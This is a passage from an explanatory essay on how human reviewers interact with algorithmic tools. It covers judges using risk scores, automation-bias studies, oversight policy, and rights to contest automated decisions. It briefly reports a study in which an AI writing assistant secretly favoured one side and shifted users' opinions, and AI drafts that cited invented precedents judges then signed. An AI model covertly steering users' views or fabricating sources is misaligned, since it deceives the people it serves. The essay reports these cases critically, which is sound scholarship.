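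Yet the judges also often rejected the recommendation, and could do so by giving the member of staff on the phone a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation against money bail covered about 90% of defendants, but only 32% had avoided money bail before the law took effect. Even if that share rose by 15 points, judges must still have demanded money in roughly half of the cases where the recommendation was against it. The tool therefore strongly influenced the same judges who often overrode it, and an override rate alone would have hidden that influence.

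Albright thinks the recommendation worked because it changed who would get the blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point to the legislature only if the release followed its recommendation. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since nobody recorded the judges' reasoning. Judges may also have paid attention because the recommendation came from a statute, and the same recommendation from a software supplier might have carried less weight.

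If Albright is right, rules about responsibility can change decisions. A rule that makes the official "exclusively" accountable, like the Supreme Court of India's draft regulation 8, takes away this cover. Some officials would check more carefully, but others might choose whichever decision is least likely to get them into trouble, which for a judge deciding bail usually means detaining the defendant.

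The recommendation may also have protected judges from blame more in some places than in others. Judges who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation, so Black defendants gained less from it than white defendants with the same score.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. The sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for people who scored below a cutoff. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

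The score clearly influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended diversion. Statewide, the tool did not change how many nonviolent offenders went to prison or jail, or the average length of their sentences. Sentences did become longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The version of their paper published in 2024 also found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

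Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool arrived, the chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points.

Judges who spared a 20-year-old with a high score had a second aim that the tool left out and the law allowed, so they weren't necessarily misreading the risk. A researcher who counts only reoffending would record some of these decisions as mistakes. The decisions were also the judges' own, so the judges, not the software, are responsible for being more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

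Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders. The guidelines used it only to allow longer sentences for people with high scores, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from a political backlash if they were lenient and the person reoffended. Several judges told them in interviews that releasing the wrong person is worse for a judge than jailing the wrong person. Albright's explanation for Kentucky is similar.

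### Good and bad overrides

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined whether judges who override a tool are more like Judge C or Judge D. Nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so they used the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random and some judges released far more people than others. The defendants released by lenient judges give an idea of how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

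NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary for general readers, describes a study of judges in one US city, with data starting in October 2016. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the sample had 62 judges, so this group may have been only about six people.

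The two groups reacted to different facts. The successful judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although an out-of-state address does not predict misconduct particularly well.

All of these judges controlled the outcome, so it is fair to ask them to explain their overrides. But most used that control badly, at least if the aim of bail is to prevent missed hearings and new offences. A court that adds a human reviewer as a safeguard may therefore make more errors than the tool would have made alone. The court would be partly at fault, because judges rarely learn how their overrides turned out, and only the court can collect the figures and show them to the judges.

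Judges also differ widely in how often they depart from a tool. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the tool often did so because they gave more weight to criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. According to *Judging Risk*, a law review article, a federal judge found that local judges in Harris County had rejected release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. Whether a defendant is released may therefore depend more on the judge than on the score.

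### A randomised trial with one judge

The first randomised trial of a risk tool in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for nine risk factors. The court showed the PSA's result in even-numbered cases and withheld it in odd-numbered ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial covered 1,891 cases and that decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of the cases where it was shown. But the rates of decisions that turned out too lenient or too harsh did not differ significantly between the two groups.

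The 70% figure overstates the tool's influence, because many of these decisions would have been the same without it. The comparison between the groups is better evidence, and it suggests that the tool changed few decisions, or changed about as many for the worse as for the better.

However, Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part. The 1,891 cases are a decent sample of that judge's decisions, but one judge is too few to show how judges in general respond.

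Raji and Liu also argue that the trial's design may have affected its result. A judge who sees a score in only half of their cases may ignore it to treat everyone alike, but might have relied on it more if every case had come with one. Judges may also pay less attention to the tool if it labels too many people high-risk or if they notice it making mistakes. Using data from the trial, Raji and Liu simulated these effects and found that the estimated benefit of a tool could change with the design of the experiment. So a court that introduced the PSA for every case might not get the same result as Dane County.

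Older studies suggest larger effects but are less reliable. A meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, combined 22 observational studies and found that risk tools cut the odds of incarceration by 37%. In a court that jailed half of its defendants, that would lower the share to about 39%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, which seems to understate it. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

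### Pilots, radiologists and volunteers

Much of the worry about automation bias comes from research outside the law. In a simulated flying task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students a computer aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to report an event that the instruments showed, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong automated suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%. These were trained professionals doing their normal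 work, so training alone is not a good reason to expect judges to be immune.

In experiments on criminal justice, people seem to follow an algorithm's advice less readily. Participants in one experiment changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice (Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019). In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict the behaviour of real defendants. Those who saw the algorithm's prediction did better than those who didn't, but much worse than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected predictions for Black and white defendants differently when the risk was high.

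Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, to test whether people would follow an algorithm's advice despite warning signs from other sources. They found no automation bias, meaning that people followed an algorithm no more readily than they followed a human expert. This comparison would not detect people who trusted both too much.

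In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently shaken the Dutch government, had made the civil servants wary. If so, civil servants in a country without such a scandal, or even in the Netherlands ten years later, might show the pattern.

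*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment, in which 48 Americans with no legal training decided whether to grant parole, both alone and with an AI recommendation, in varying order. The recommendations were simulated and were right exactly half the time, so somebody who ignored them would have agreed with them in about half the cases. The participants agreed in 59%, as if they had followed the advice blindly in about one case in six and ignored it in the rest. Their accuracy was about 60% with or without the recommendations.

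In a third condition, participants also saw a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Agreement fell only slightly, to 57%, but Daish and colleagues report that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with the recommendations, and 11 with both the recommendations and the charts.

This finding is doubtful because participants made eight decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and gaps due to luck shrink as the number of decisions grows. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by luck. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but the gaps they found are so close to these that luck could explain them.

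### Why courts and laboratories differ

Laboratory volunteers usually see only the facts the algorithm uses. A judge also sees the defendant, hears from two lawyers and may have a police report. This extra information may be important or merely distracting, so a judge has more reasons, good and bad, to depart from a score. Volunteers are normally asked to predict what a defendant will do, whereas a judge has to decide what should happen to the defendant. Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants would look like a simple error in a prediction task.

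Judges also face different consequences from paid volunteers, who won't be attacked in a newspaper for freeing the wrong person. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of judges making pretrial decisions, points out that a score that misrepresents a risk can damage both its own legitimacy and that of the official who used it. A judge who worries about this may avoid relying on the score, while another may welcome the score as protection.

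The length of a study also matters. Daish's participants took about an hour, but the effects in Kentucky and Virginia faded over years, so a short experiment would have measured only the initial effects.

The radiologists' results probably differ from the judges' mainly because the tasks differ. A suggestion about a scan looks like a technical answer from a machine that may have detected something the doctor missed. A risk score is one more opinion on a question that judges answered for centuries without it. But judges have also deferred to other people's opinions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite 1975 research by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

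Hardly any of this research covers people like the legal aid caseworker with four minutes per file. Workload affects how much people rely on automated advice, and the caseworker has a heavier workload than a judge, less independence, and no lawyers arguing in front of them. A means test also looks like a technical answer, as a scan does. The Kentucky judges' resistance to automated advice therefore does not show that caseworkers check it properly.

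### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who co-wrote *Disparate Interactions*, thinks that requiring human oversight is the wrong response to automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require some form of it. Green argues that these policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a human can correct them, although the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably. He concludes that the policies offer little protection, make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and give agencies and suppliers a person to blame when something goes wrong.

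The last step resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green also worries about what happens before any error. A legislature that would never let software decide who goes to jail might accept a risk score because a judge makes the final decision. If the judge's review adds nothing, the legislature has approved a system it would otherwise have rejected.

Green's second step was mostly about people who defer too much. The American judges suggest a different problem, since they often reject the advice and most of them do so badly. This supports his argument, because a policy that relies on humans to correct a tool fails in both cases. It also weakens the claim that reviewers aren't responsible for the outcome. Judge D exercises judgment rather than simply approving the tool's advice, so somebody jailed because of an out-of-state address has a complaint against the judge.

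Defenders of oversight can reply that most policies have required it without giving reviewers the time, information and authority they need. The EU AI Act's duties on suppliers of AI systems and the organizations that use them are meant to provide some of these. Kentucky's judges had the authority but only a few minutes on the phone, and pretrial staff gave them a risk level without the points it was based on. Their performance is weak evidence of what a reviewer with enough time and information could do.

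This reply works better when the reviewer has something to check the output against. The legal aid caseworker can compare it with the form and the rules, so time and information could make this review meaningful. A judge with a risk score has no such standard. Even with another hour, the judge can only look for facts the tool lacked, like a move to escape a violent partner, and decide whether the risk justifies jail.

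Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate and that its plan for human oversight works in practice. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This is a reasonable demand, and it takes little effort to meet for fixed-rule software. Airports project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to see whether staff notice. A legal aid board could similarly add invented files with known errors to its caseworkers' queues. If the caseworkers caught hardly any of the errors, the board could no longer claim that a human checks every refusal.

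### Draft judgments

Studies of risk scores are a poor guide to generative drafting tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document generation out of their review. They explain that researchers can check a prediction against a missed hearing or a new offence, but the legal correctness of an opinion is very hard to measure.

A score gives a busy judge more to read, so ignoring it saves time, whereas accepting a draft saves the judge from having to write one. Kentucky's judges may have gone back to their old ways partly because those were easier, but with drafts the easier option is to rely more on the software.

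Overrides are also harder to define. A judge may rewrite half the sentences in a draft but keep its outcome, choice of precedents and account of the evidence, or reject it completely by changing only "allowed" to "dismissed". Because a draft comes with reasons, it can also persuade a judge before they have formed their own view. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about social media with an AI assistant that secretly favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards.

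The closest evidence from legal work comes from a randomised trial with law students, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025). The students did six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with none. Both tools improved the quality of the work and made the students faster at most tasks. But students who used one of the tools, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, handed in some invented material that they had not caught. Today's models invent less, which makes each draft safer but may also make reviewers less alert to the errors that remain.

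Judges in New Jersey, Mississippi and Mumbai have signed rulings that cited invented precedents, so review can fail completely. Nobody knows how often it fails, because there is no count of the drafts that judges have checked and corrected. In England, judges do not generally have to disclose their use of AI, so a researcher could not tell which judgments involved it.

### A trial with planted errors

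To settle the question for judges, a trial would have to randomise judges as well as cases. Some judges would never see the tool's output, some would see it in half of their cases and some in all. That would show whether Dane County's judge ignored the score because it was available in only some cases. The trial would need dozens of judges and several years, since the effects in Kentucky took that long to fade.

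In a random sample of cases, judges would also record a provisional decision before seeing the output. This would distinguish Judge A from Judge B. Judges should not do this in every case, because people who write down a first answer tend to stick to it. For draft judgments, a panel of experienced judges could assess the reasoning and check it against the file, without knowing which judgments began as AI drafts.

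Researchers could test how much protection human review adds by asking judges to work through closed cases with planted errors, such as an invented precedent, a summary that leaves out a witness, or a score calculated from somebody else's record. They would then measure the share of errors that the judges failed to correct. The cases should be closed because it would be wrong to experiment on a real defendant by giving the judge false advice.

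A legal aid board could run a simpler version in a week. Suppose 40 caseworkers each check 50 invented files, ten of which wrongly omit the child allowance. Half the caseworkers get four minutes per file and the other half get ten minutes. In each group, some see only the total and the others see a list of the allowances.

| | Total only | Total and list of allowances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four minutes per file | 10 caseworkers, 100 planted errors | 10 caseworkers, 100 planted errors |
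| Ten minutes per file | 10 caseworkers, 100 planted errors | 10 caseworkers, 100 planted errors |

If caseworkers who had four minutes and saw only a total caught 5 of the 100 errors in their cases, it would be unreasonable to discipline the one who confirmed the decision to refuse the applicant. If those who had the list caught 90 in the same time, the fault would lie mainly with whoever designed or approved a screen without it. If the board then added the list, a caseworker who still missed the allowance would have a much weaker excuse.

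## Can the affected person discover and contest the error?

When a reviewer misses an error, the person it harms may be the only one left who can catch it. The parent in the invented legal aid case knows that she has a child, but she can use that knowledge only if she learns that software calculated her income, gets reasons for the refusal, and can see which data and rules the software used. Someone with the power to change the result must then review it, and the board must remedy the error. Contestability depends on all five steps, and a failure at each step protects a different person.

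| Step | How it could fail for the parent | Who avoids awkward questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The letter doesn't mention software, so she assumes a caseworker did the sum | The board, which chose the software |
| Reasons | The letter gives no reason except that her income is too high | The caseworker, who never has to explain why they confirmed the refusal |
| Data and logic | She can't see which allowances the software deducted | The supplier, which left one out |
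| Reconsideration | Another caseworker spends four minutes looking at the same "850" | The manager who set the time limit |
| Remedy | The board corrects her file and no others | The ministry, which pays nothing to the other 1,499 families |

### Learning that software was used

Some couples who want to marry in Britain get a letter saying that the Home Office is investigating whether their marriage is a sham. According to an account published by the Legal Action Group, people who receive such letters often don't know that software helped to select them. The Home Office used a machine learning tool to sort couples, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, spent 2020 to 2022 sending freedom of information requests to find out how it worked. It learned that the tool used eight criteria, but the department disclosed only two of them, the couple's age difference and whether they had travelled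 together. One request for an internal review took nearly eight months.

In early 2023 the charity's lawyers wrote to the Home Office about a possible court case and discovered that the tool now had six criteria. Officials had also begun checking every high-risk referral by hand. Much of what the charity had learned was already out of date, and nobody had told it when or why the criteria changed.

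Leslie (2024), in *AI and automation*, reported similar problems raised at a meeting of lawyers and campaign groups. Public bodies often refused requests by citing a risk to law enforcement, without considering whether the risk was real. Leslie wanted Parliament to require public bodies to publish details of their systems under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for the UK government's public register of such tools.

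A register helps lawyers and journalists know where to look. One that recorded each version of a system with its dates would also have saved the Public Law Project a good deal of time. But a parent who has just lost her chance of getting a lawyer is unlikely to search a government register, and the entry for the software would not tell her whether it had handled her case.

Governments also seem to find it easier to list their AI systems than to tell people about them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces this in American policy. The federal government has required agencies to list their uses of AI since 2020. In 2024 it added duties to notify people, let them opt out, and offer human review and appeal. The policy that replaced these rules in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeals, but dropped notice and the right to opt out, so people may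 not know there is anything to appeal. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing this instruction creates no enforceable rights.

A sentence in the refusal letter disclosing the use of an automated system would help the parent more than any register, and it would cost almost nothing. People in court may not get even that disclosure, because English judges do not generally have to say that they used AI.

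### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

Eric Loomis knew that software had scored him, but he couldn't check the score. Wisconsin prosecutors charged him over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included bar charts from the risk assessment tool COMPAS, which rated him high risk for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

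The report also warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long. At the hearing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

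Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, in three ways. He said it violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighed the factors. He said it also violated his right to an individual sentence, because the score described a group of similar offenders. His third objection was that COMPAS took his gender into account.

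The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, the justices pointed out that the report listed 21 questions and Loomis's answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, and that he could have corrected any mistakes. They added that Loomis had seen the same report as the sentencing judge.

This answers only half of the complaint. Loomis could have corrected the number of arrests, but he could not have found out whether 11 arrests would have lowered his score. The judge knew no more about the formula than Loomis did, so nobody in the courtroom could check it.

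The justices accepted that the group data would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but not if a judge weighed it along with other facts. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men. The justices held that using gender made the score more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

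Northpointe had asked to file a brief about its product, COMPAS, but the court refused. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result of the case, called the refusal a mistake. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available".

The sentencing judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and this statement mattered most in the end. It may well be true, given Loomis's record. But a defendant has no way to test such a statement, and if appeal courts accept it, almost any error in a score counts as harmless.

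The Wisconsin Supreme Court did set limits for future cases. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that contains a COMPAS score has to carry five warnings:

- The supplier has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
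- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet tested the tool's accuracy on Wisconsin's population.
- The supplier developed the tool for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that these warnings would not work. They don't show how strong the criticisms are, and judges can't assess this themselves when the formula is secret. The comment also argued that people find it hard to go against a number from an algorithm, and may shift their own judgment towards it without noticing.

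Later research on bail and sentencing found that American judges defied risk tools quite often, which makes the psychological argument less convincing. The point about information still holds. A judge who is warned that a risk score may be inaccurate needs to know by how much and in which direction. Without that, judges may ignore sound scores or trust bad ones.

The comment suggested that courts could exclude tools whose methods are secret. This seems a better rule than the warnings, and courts could still use risk scores, because the point system for the Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Dane County trial, is public. Wisconsin's approach instead favored the supplier of COMPAS, equivant, which told customers in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the court had affirmed the use of its product.

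### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European judges have been less willing to accept trade secrecy as a sufficient reason to refuse an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK because an automated assessment by the credit rating firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked how the firm had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

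CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain. The firm challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019. That judgment became final, and the city of Vienna was supposed to enforce it. The firm told CK nothing more, but the city decided that it had already done enough. She sued again, and the Viennese judges asked the EU's highest court what a proper explanation had to contain.

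The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A complex system does not excuse the firm from this duty, and handing over an algorithm does not fulfil it, because most people could not understand the algorithm. The judges suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK, the person affected in this case, how far different personal data would have changed the result.

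If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR.

This is a much better way to handle secrecy than Wisconsin's. Under a similar rule, a judge could have examined the COMPAS formula in private and told Loomis whether one fewer arrest would have mattered. It also lets someone other than the firm check that the explanation is true, which CK needed because the explanation she received didn't fit the outcome.

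Her case also shows how slow such rights can be to enforce. More than five years after she won a final judgment, she was still in court over what the firm had to tell her about a ten-euro phone contract.

### Which rights apply to legal aid and courts

The right to an explanation that CK relied on covers only decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. These are decisions made without real human involvement, or scores that someone else draws on heavily, as in the SCHUFA case. Article 22(3) guarantees the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, but only where the decision is based on a contract or consent. Legal aid bodies usually act under a statute, for which Article 22 requires only "suitable measures". Boardman and Lölfing note that the judges in SCHUFA, drawing on the GDPR's preamble, interpreted suitable measures to include the same three rights. A legal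 aid applicant in the EU therefore probably has a right to contest a fully automated refusal, but would not learn of it from Article 22(3).

Article 86 of the EU AI Act will fill part of the gap. It covers decisions that a deploying body bases on output from most high-risk AI systems, even when a human makes the decision. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This would help someone whose judge had read a risk score. But it gives them no right to have the decision changed. Like the Act's other rules on high-risk systems, Article 86 doesn't cover an ordinary means-test calculator, and people probably can't use it before December 2027.

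Britain has instead loosened its rules through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules came into force on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

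The British rules are clearer than Article 22(3) in one respect, because the safeguards apply whether the decision rests on a contract, consent or a statute. But they apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement". The refused parent therefore has these rights only if the caseworker's four-minute check was an empty formality, and she would have to prove that with evidence from the board's files. The board has an incentive to insist that a human looked carefully. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations provide meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A planted-error test of the caseworkers would be a good way to find out whether their checks are meaningful, and the ICO could reasonably ask for one.

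These rights are weakest against judges. The GDPR applies to courts, but data protection authorities may not supervise them when they act in their judicial capacity. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that this includes letting journalists see case files. To protect judicial independence, EU countries can also restrict people's rights, and Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 exempts courts acting judicially from requests for personal data. A litigant in London therefore can't use such a request to get the AI summary that a judge read before the hearing. The AI Act also bars regulators of AI products from interfering with judging.

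These exceptions make sense because a government regulator with access to judges' notes could put pressure on the judges. People can also appeal against a judgment, which they often can't do against a credit score. But an appeal works only if the error is visible in the judge's reasons, and errors caused by a bad summary often aren't. If the exceptions remain, courts should at least tell the parties when AI summarised the evidence, and let them see the summary.

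A legal aid agency inside a ministry does not act judicially, so these exceptions don't protect it. They might apply in Germany, where judges decide on legal aid for civil litigation.

### One complaint and 1,500 errors

The American law professor Danielle Keats Citron made the classic argument for procedural protections for individuals in *Technological Due Process* (2008). One of her examples was Colorado, where programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the public benefits system. She wanted agencies to record the rules their software applied in each case, and officials hearing appeals to explain in detail how far they relied on the software.

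Citron also saw a flaw in how American courts decide what procedure the government owes someone. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the person's interest and the likely value of an extra safeguard against its cost. Suppose an expert would charge 10,000 to examine the legal aid software, and the parent's legal help is worth 2,000. The expert looks too expensive if the report helps only her. But the same report would help 1,500 families a year, at less than seven per family.

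Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that American law should give people a right to challenge significant AI decisions. Many scholars at the time preferred to regulate whole systems. Kaminski and Urban pointed out that the law already has workable dispute procedures in other areas. An American who disputes a credit card charge, for instance, doesn't have to pay the disputed amount while the card company investigates, whereas someone who disputes a legal aid refusal normally goes without a lawyer in the meantime.

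Critics reply that individual rights miss systematic errors, because few people complain and each complaint fixes one file. The available figures support them. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) puts disputes under American credit reporting law at about 8 million a year among 200 million consumers, or 4%, and requests for personal data under the GDPR at 2 to 5 per 1,000 people. If the board refuses 10,000 applicants a year, 1,500 of them wrongly, and 4% of those 1,500 complain, then 60 families will get their legal aid and 1,440 will not. The real rate could be higher, because people who have just been refused legal aid have more reason to complain than the average consumer, or lower, because many of them can't manage a legal dispute without a lawyer.

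Even well-advised complaints can leave a system unchanged. Leslie reports that public bodies often resolve a client's problem before the case reaches court, so no judge rules on the software. Robodebt lasted for years partly because the Australian government accepted its defeats in individual cases without changing the scheme.

Group lawsuits can contest errors that affect many people at once. Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed 20 Australian lawyers, campaigners and academics about suing over automated decisions for *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*. The litigators were the most enthusiastic, while others saw court as a last resort. The main obstacles were cost, the risk of having to pay the other side's lawyers, and rules about who can sue. Fraser and Stardust also point out that the Robodebt class action won a great deal of money but set no binding precedent, because the parties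 settled.

In the Netherlands, a group of organisations challenged SyRI, a system that searched government databases for signs of fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it breached the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. Because organisations brought the case, it didn't depend on someone first finding out that SyRI had flagged them, which is a big advantage over individual complaints when people aren't notified.

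Audits don't depend on anybody complaining. If an auditor recalculated 100 of the board's refusals, chosen at random, about 15 would be wrong, and the pattern would be obvious by the fifth or sixth. But a finding that 15% of refusals are wrong doesn't help a parent prove that hers is one of them, and somebody still has to act on it. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, New York City's rules on auditing AI for bias made companies go through the procedure but left fixing problems to other mechanisms.

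Individual rights and audits can therefore work together, at least for fixed-rule software. One lawyer's complaint about the faulty online divorce form led court staff to search tens of thousands of cases. When a public body changes a decision because of a software error, the law should require it to look for everyone else affected by the same error and write to them.

### Testing the software yourself

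*Beyond Explanation* also proposes a right for people who receive an adverse decision. Within 30 days, they could ask to run up to 50 altered versions of their own case through the same version of the software to see whether the result changed. If the result changed in a way that looked unjustified, they could appeal, and the organisation would have to explain the difference. The supplier would not have to reveal its formula. Stewart calls this an evidentiary right because it gives people evidence, not just an explanation.

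The parent's case shows the difference. The board could truthfully tell her that she would have qualified if her income had been 150 lower. That explanation is clear, but it would not reveal the error. If she could test the software herself, she might change "one child" to "no children", find that the result was still 850, and realize that the software had ignored her child.

Her discovery would not be grounds for an appeal under the proposal's criteria. All of them require a result that changes when it shouldn't, such as a job applicant's score that rises under a different name. The criteria would also need to cover results like hers, which stay the same when they should change.

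Testing would also be useful against risk scores. The woman in the earlier example, who had moved three times to escape a violent partner, could enter one address instead of three and see her score fall from high to medium. Her lawyer could then tell the judge which fact had raised the score and why it was misleading in her case, although this wouldn't prove the score wrong. The test would have to be available at the bail hearing, because by the time a report arrived 30 days later, she would have spent most of her five weeks in jail.

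Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Among the cases that had finished, people with some access to evidence about the system won 93%, while people without access won 1 in 11. The quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference to whether they won. These results are weaker evidence for the proposal than they look because, as Stewart accepts, they don't show that access causes success. Lawyers take on strong cases, and strong cases get further.

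A more basic problem is how Stewart, who coded every case alone, defined access. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and none if their claims were general. But people with specific claims tend to win regardless of access. The paper also gives the number of finished cases without access as 11 in one place and 13 in another. The argument for a right to test software is stronger than these numbers and doesn't depend on them.

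English courts have already required some public bodies to disclose or explain the tools behind their decisions. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) describe a case in which the drug company Eisai wanted to see how a health service body had judged whether Eisai's product was worth the money. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that fairness required the body to give Eisai a working version of its model. Two years later, the same court made a London council explain the tool it used to set budgets for people's care, while accepting that this would be a burden. As in *Ames*, the judges gave little weight to confidentiality or inconvenience.

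Unlike Eisai, most people who are refused legal aid do not have the staff to run an economic model. Stewart suggests publicly funded testing services and a standard set of tests that would run automatically on request. For a means test, this set could be very short, with one test for each allowance.

### Refused a lawyer, and needing one

A legal aid refusal is unusually hard to contest because it takes away the help that people would use to contest it. The error is also hard to notice. The software has found that the parent's income is too high for legal aid, so anyone looking at her file would assume that she can pay a lawyer and doesn't need help with the appeal.

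Time limits make the error even harder to contest. In the invented case, she has 14 days to appeal. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to answer a request for personal data, and can extend that by two more. If it took the full month, the explanation she has a right to would arrive about two weeks too late. Testing rights with a 30-day limit would have the same flaw unless the appeal deadline were extended until the result arrived.

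The simplest solution is to put the calculation in the refusal letter, with every allowance in the rules listed next to the amount deducted:

| Allowance | Amount deducted |
| --- | --- |
| Housing and other allowances | 600 |
| Child | 0 |

A parent who reads "Child: 0" can see that something is wrong without a lawyer or a technical expert. This works only if the board takes the list from the rules rather than the software, because software that has no child allowance would leave out that line.

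Some people will still need help because of language, disability or a more complicated mistake. The board could pay for half an hour with an independent adviser for anyone who challenges a refusal, whatever their income. If 400 of the 10,000 people refused each year challenged the decision, the advice would take 200 hours, far less than the thousands of hours the board saves by using software.

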